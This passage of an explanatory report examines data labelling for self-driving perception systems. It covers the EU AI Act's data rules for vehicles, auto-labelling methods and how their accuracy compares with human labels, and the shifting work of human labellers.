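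Two other standards are relevant but more general. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a detector fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. The ISO/IEC 5259 series helps organisations in any industry measure and manage the quality of data for machine learning. Neither is known to set a maximum share of wrong labels. This fits the practitioners' complaint that labelling lacks shared standards.

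A single error limit for all labels would be a poor guide to safety. If 1% of the objects in a dataset are unlabelled, they could be a few distant parked cars in each scene or nearly all the people in wheelchairs. Useful limits would have to be specific to the kind of object, its distance and the type of error.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to vehicle labels?

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems, including its annotation and labelling. Training, validation and test data must suit the system's purpose and represent the conditions of use well enough. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", according to the European Commission's *Article 10*. The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, omits this qualification. The article sets no numerical limit on errors.

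Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also doesn't apply directly to cars and trucks. These have their own approval rules, which are listed in Section B of the Act's annex on product laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*, points 18 and 19; Dastra). Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them. The European Union kept this exception when it amended the Act in July 2026.

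The data rules can still affect vehicles indirectly. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules under the vehicle safety regulation, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the data rules in Article 10 (the European Commission's *Article 109* gives the wording). Because it only has to take them into account, the Commission keeps some freedom over what carmakers will have to do.

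The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, and their dates now differ by product. It moved machinery, which can include industrial robots, to Section B.

| AI system | How the data requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Section A products | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
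| High-risk AI in cars and trucks | Through future rules under vehicle law | No deadline in the Act |

Makers of robots covered by the machinery rules therefore have a date by which requirements reflecting Article 10 should apply. For carmakers, the amendment's introduction says only that vehicle law and the other Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

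## How much human labelling do perception systems still need?

Software now makes most of the labels in the largest driving datasets. Waymo trained a perception model on more than 50 million automatically labelled driving segments, then on 600,000 segments labelled by people (Li, Huang and colleagues, *STELLAR*, 2026).

The dataset covers 169,000 hours of driving, too much to label by hand. In the earlier worked example, a 20-second lidar sequence took an estimated 3.7 hours to label with key frames. At that rate, the whole dataset would take about 113 million hours, or a year's work for some 56,000 people.

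If the 600,000 human-labelled segments each last ten seconds, like the others, and people labelled them as fully as in the worked example, the labelling took about 1.1 million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work for one person. The amount of human work can therefore stay large even when people make only a very small share of the labels.

### How auto-labelling works

The model in a car has a fraction of a second to identify what is around it, and it has only the sensor data recorded so far. An auto-labelling program runs after the drive, so it can use a much larger model and the whole recording. If a parked van is half hidden when it first appears and fully visible two seconds later, the program can use the later view to correct the earlier boxes.

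Another Waymo team, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), set out the basic method for lidar in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*.

1. A detector searches each frame for objects, using the lidar points from five consecutive frames. It repeats the search with the point cloud turned to ten different angles and merges the results, which would take too long in a moving car.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
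3. Software collects the lidar points around that object from every frame and decides whether the object moved. For vehicles, a simple classifier gets this right more than 99% of the time.
4. If a car is parked, the program merges its points from all frames and fits a single box. If the car is moving, a model refines the box in each frame, using the points from neighbouring frames and the car's path.
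5. The finished boxes become training labels for a smaller model that is fast enough to run in the car.

On Waymo's public dataset, this raised the average precision (AP) for vehicles from 74.6 with a single-frame detector to 84.5, counting detections as matches at an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. With the stricter threshold of 0.8, it raised AP from 43.3 to 57.8.

The team also tested how many human labels the method could replace. It trained the auto-labeller on 79 sequences labelled by people, then used it to label another 719. A small model trained on both sets scored 70.0, compared with 71.2 when people had labelled all 798 sequences and 64.3 when it was trained on only the 79. The automatic labels made up for 5.7 of the 6.9 points lost by using fewer human labels.

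The auto-labeller missed some badly hidden objects and some pedestrians in unusual poses, such as sitting.

### Are automatic labels as accurate as human ones?

Three experienced labellers each relabelled five Waymo sequences. Qi and colleagues scored the new human labels and the automatic ones against Waymo's published labels.

| Vehicle labels | AP, IoU of 0.7 | AP, IoU of 0.8 | AP seen from above, IoU of 0.8 |
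|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 86.5 | 60.5 | 86.3 |
| Auto-labeller | 85.4 | 56.9 | 87.6 |

*DetZero* (2023) reported an auto-labeller that beat the human average by 3.8 points at an IoU of 0.7, but its labels included fewer distant pedestrians than the human labels did.

Neither result proves that software labels vehicles more accurately than people do. The scores measure agreement with Waymo's published labels, and the auto-labellers were trained on labels made under the same rules. A person who placed a box more accurately than the published label would have lost points. AP also requires a confidence score for every box, which people don't provide. Qi and colleagues used the number of lidar points in the box instead, and this may have lowered the human score. The five sequences cover less than two minutes of driving.

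In *Drones as Annotators*, Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026) scored human and automatic labels against a reference that didn't come from human labelling. They drove a second vehicle through the scene, took its size from the manufacturer and worked out its position from its own lidar. Their auto-labeller uses a drone hovering about 120 metres above a junction, so few vehicles are hidden from its view. It converts the drone's detections into rough cuboids, then adjusts them to fit the lidar points recorded on the ground.

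| Labels for the second vehicle | AP, IoU of 0.5 | AP, IoU of 0.7 | Average position error | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8 | 67.6 | 0.24 m | 1.2° |
| Automatic | 99.6 | 50.8 | 0.41 m | 3.1° |

Human labellers and the auto-labeller both almost always found the vehicle, but the humans placed it more accurately. The humans also had more help, including data from roadside lidars and three rounds of review. The test covered 447 frames of one vehicle at one junction. This auto-labeller needs no training on human labels, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate a trained one like Waymo's would be.

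The difference in accuracy carried over to the models. A detector trained on the automatic labels scored 73.5 instead of 83.4 at an IoU of 0.5, and 20.9 instead of 41.2 at 0.7.

Software can do better than people when it has information they lack. The self-driving company Aurora uses a vision-language model to identify a vehicle's make, model and generation from camera images and supply its factory dimensions. Aurora's in-house labellers then start from a box of that size. Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) report in *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* that the best vision-language model identified 98% of vehicles correctly. In one case, the lidar had reached only the rear half of a Volvo, and the human label was 62 cm too short. The paper gives such cases as examples and does not measure how often the model was right and the labeller wrong.

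Labelling camera images automatically can save almost all the money and time that human labelling takes, if a somewhat less accurate detector is acceptable. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimates that labelling four image datasets automatically costs $1.18 and takes 1.27 hours, while human labelling would cost about $124,000 and take 6,703 hours. The paper's figures for average score per dollar imply an AP of about 38 for detectors trained on automatic labels and 44 for those trained on human labels, at an IoU of 0.5.

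Three-dimensional boxes generated from single photographs need more correction. In *LabelAny3D* (2026), people accepted 3,146 automatic boxes unchanged, made small corrections to 2,227 and rejected 466, so they corrected or rejected about 46%. The share with errors may be higher, because people tend to accept suggestions.

Radar auto-labelling still depends on other sensors. In *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors*, Sun, Roldan and Fioranelli (2025) trained a radar model on labels made from lidar and camera data. The model reached just over 65% of the lidar's detection performance. That figure measures the model's performance, not the accuracy of the labels it was trained on, and radar's own limits could explain much of the gap.

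Automatic radar labels are likely to be worst in fog, where radar is most useful, because fog degrades camera images and lidar data. Hu and colleagues studied how different levels of fog affect their camera-based labels. False radar points from reflections add more errors, and *4D-CAAL* (2026) describes them as a critical problem for automatic labelling. People still have to check these cases, as the K-Radar team did when snow covered its lidar.

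### Other ways to need fewer labels

A model can learn a lot about images or point clouds before it sees any driving labels. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving model whose vision part learned to reproduce the outputs of four general vision models on unlabelled images. This training needed no detection, segmentation, lane or depth labels from driving data. But one of the four, Meta's Segment Anything Model, originally learned from outlines that people had helped to draw, so pretraining can still depend on earlier human labelling.

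A developer can also label fewer scenes by choosing them well. One common method is to select the frames where the model's predictions are least certain. *4D-CAAL* cites the radar dataset Astyx, for which software proposed labels and then picked out the uncertain ones for people to correct. *CausalDrive* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to describe four-second clips and list critical events, so that developers can search for difficult situations.

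These methods can't find every gap. If a model misses someone sitting on the kerb and its confidence score is high, that person's presence won't cause the scene to be selected. People therefore still need to look through some randomly chosen recordings and decide which rare situations matter.

A simulator places every object in a scene, so it can output an exact bounding box for each one and produce any number of labelled crashes or snowstorms. People still have to decide what to simulate, and they need labelled real recordings to check that a model trained on artificial scenes also works on real ones.

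The most radical approach is to train a single model to turn sensor data into a driving path. The path a human driver took can serve as the label, so the model may need no boxes. DriveZero takes its training paths from another model that learned to drive by trial and error, rather than from human drivers.

Many of these models also learn from descriptions of what is happening and what the car should do. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that software made all of its descriptions without human supervision, although the software did better with bounding boxes or driving paths drawn into the images. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), software labels whatever rules and models can handle reliably, and people review ambiguous relations between objects, important moments and possible manoeuvres.

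Unknown objects still require manual work. The model that proposed labels for *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset of unusual road hazards, could recognise only a fixed list of classes, so people had to find and mark everything else.

Someone also has to define the classes. *AutoExpert* (2025) tests whether software can place cuboids by following the written guidelines and example images that labellers normally get. Even if the software worked perfectly, experts would still have to write the guidelines, choose the examples and check the results.

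### Why a model can't certify its own labels

If an auto-labeller makes both the training and the test labels, both sets have the same gaps. If it always misses people who are sitting down, a smaller model trained on its labels can miss them all and still get a perfect score on the test.

Comparing two auto-labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. If both learned from the same human labels, they may agree on a wrong label. Confidence scores can also miss errors, because a model can give a wrong label a high score.

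The test therefore needs information from outside the model, usually from people. Even papers on automatic labelling use human labels to show that their methods work. *OpenBox* (2025), for instance, compares its automatic boxes with human ones and tests detectors trained on the automatic boxes against human labels. People make mistakes too, but not necessarily the same ones as the model. Zhu and colleagues' second vehicle is an even more independent check, although it can only measure errors on that vehicle, not how many pedestrians are unlabelled.

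People need to check only a small sample of the automatic labels. The audit of 299 random labels described earlier can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, whether the dataset has a thousand labels or, like Waymo's, 431 billion boxes.

But the overall error rate can be low while the rate for one kind of object is high. Suppose a developer wants the same assurance for 20 kinds of object, at five distances and in six kinds of weather. That makes 600 groups, and checking 299 labels in each requires about 180,000 checks. The number of checks grows with the number of situations the developer wants to be sure about, and hardly at all with the number of miles the cars have driven.

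Training also still needs human labels, even with better auto-labellers. In Waymo's experiments, each increase in data helped less than the one before, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the limited quality of the automatic labels and partly to repetitive driving data. They still trained the model on human labels afterwards.

### What the platform heads expected in 2018

All six platform heads Schmidt interviewed were convinced that demand for labellers would keep growing. They expected software to take over more and more of the existing tasks, but thought new ones would arise as automated vehicles had to deal with new countries, weather and traffic rules. They also expected a growing market for people to judge what the vehicles did. Schmidt was more cautious about the workers' prospects, because each task could be automated or moved to a cheaper country at any time.

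There seems to be no 2026 count comparable to Schmidt's estimate of at least several hundred thousand crowdworkers labelling for the car industry, so it is impossible to say whether the total has risen or fallen. Some evidence from individual companies and projects suggests a rise, and some suggests a fall.

### The case that the work is disappearing

Several major labelling customers have closed or been sold. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota. The investment research firm Sacra argues in *Scale pivoted from AV to LLMs* that this reduced the volume of new labelling work. This is an analyst's interpretation, but it is consistent with Scale's move to language models.

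The remaining customers need fewer hours of work per label. In *Year in Review*, Kognic says that customers using its more automated methods cut their labelling costs by an average of 35% in 2025. Kognic sells these methods, so it may overstate the savings. If the figure is right, those customers would have to order 54% more labels to spend as much as before (1 / 0.65 = 1.54).

Large layoffs at labelling companies can follow the loss of a single customer, so they are weaker evidence of falling demand for labels than they appear. Sama announced in April 2026 that it was cutting 1,108 jobs in Nairobi (allAfrica, *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*), about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had reported the year before. Sama's customers include Ford and General Motors, but the cuts followed the loss of a contract with Meta, according to WeeTracker's *How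 Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub*. The cuts therefore don't show that carmakers need fewer labels.

### The case that the work is changing

Companies still hire people to label lidar data. An undated advertisement on Corporate Staffing, *Associate- Data Annotation Job DDD Kenya*, is for labellers of 3D lidar recordings from automated vehicles. Applicants must also be ready to move into quality checking, and labellers' work should shift in that direction if software produces most of the first-draft labels.

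As the platform heads predicted, people now judge vehicles' behaviour at Tesla, where hundreds of workers in Utah review driving clips. New kinds of driving model also create new tasks, and Kognic now offers tools for writing, editing and ranking the explanations that language-based driving models learn from. A labeller who used to draw a box around a cyclist might now explain why the car should wait behind the cyclist.

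Robots are a faster-growing source of work. Investment in robotics start-ups grew by 185% in 2026, to about $10 billion a quarter (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026, *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data*). Much of the new work is producing recordings. The start-up Memories.ai uses gig workers who film themselves doing physical tasks (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Companies in China are recruiting large numbers of people to collect robot data (Zhou, 2026, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*).

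These recordings need labels too, though often not bounding boxes. Scale AI's *FineART* dataset contains 40,543 recorded attempts at robot tasks. Its labels divide a task such as unpacking a box into steps, including cutting the box open, unfolding the flaps and taking out the contents (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. Some of the preparation cost may be for computing, so it isn't a direct measure of jobs.

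Chatbot training has grown as well, but few people who label street scenes can easily switch to it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that recruit specialists such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, whose pay can reach $150 an hour or more. Even this work is insecure. In December 2026 Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in the team that refines models for leading AI laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

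The platform heads were therefore right that automation would create new tasks, but those tasks don't necessarily go to the same people. Someone in Venezuela who learned to draw precise boxes in 2018 has little advantage in filming factory work in India or correcting a chatbot's legal advice. That person can lose their vehicle labelling work even if the industry employs more people overall.
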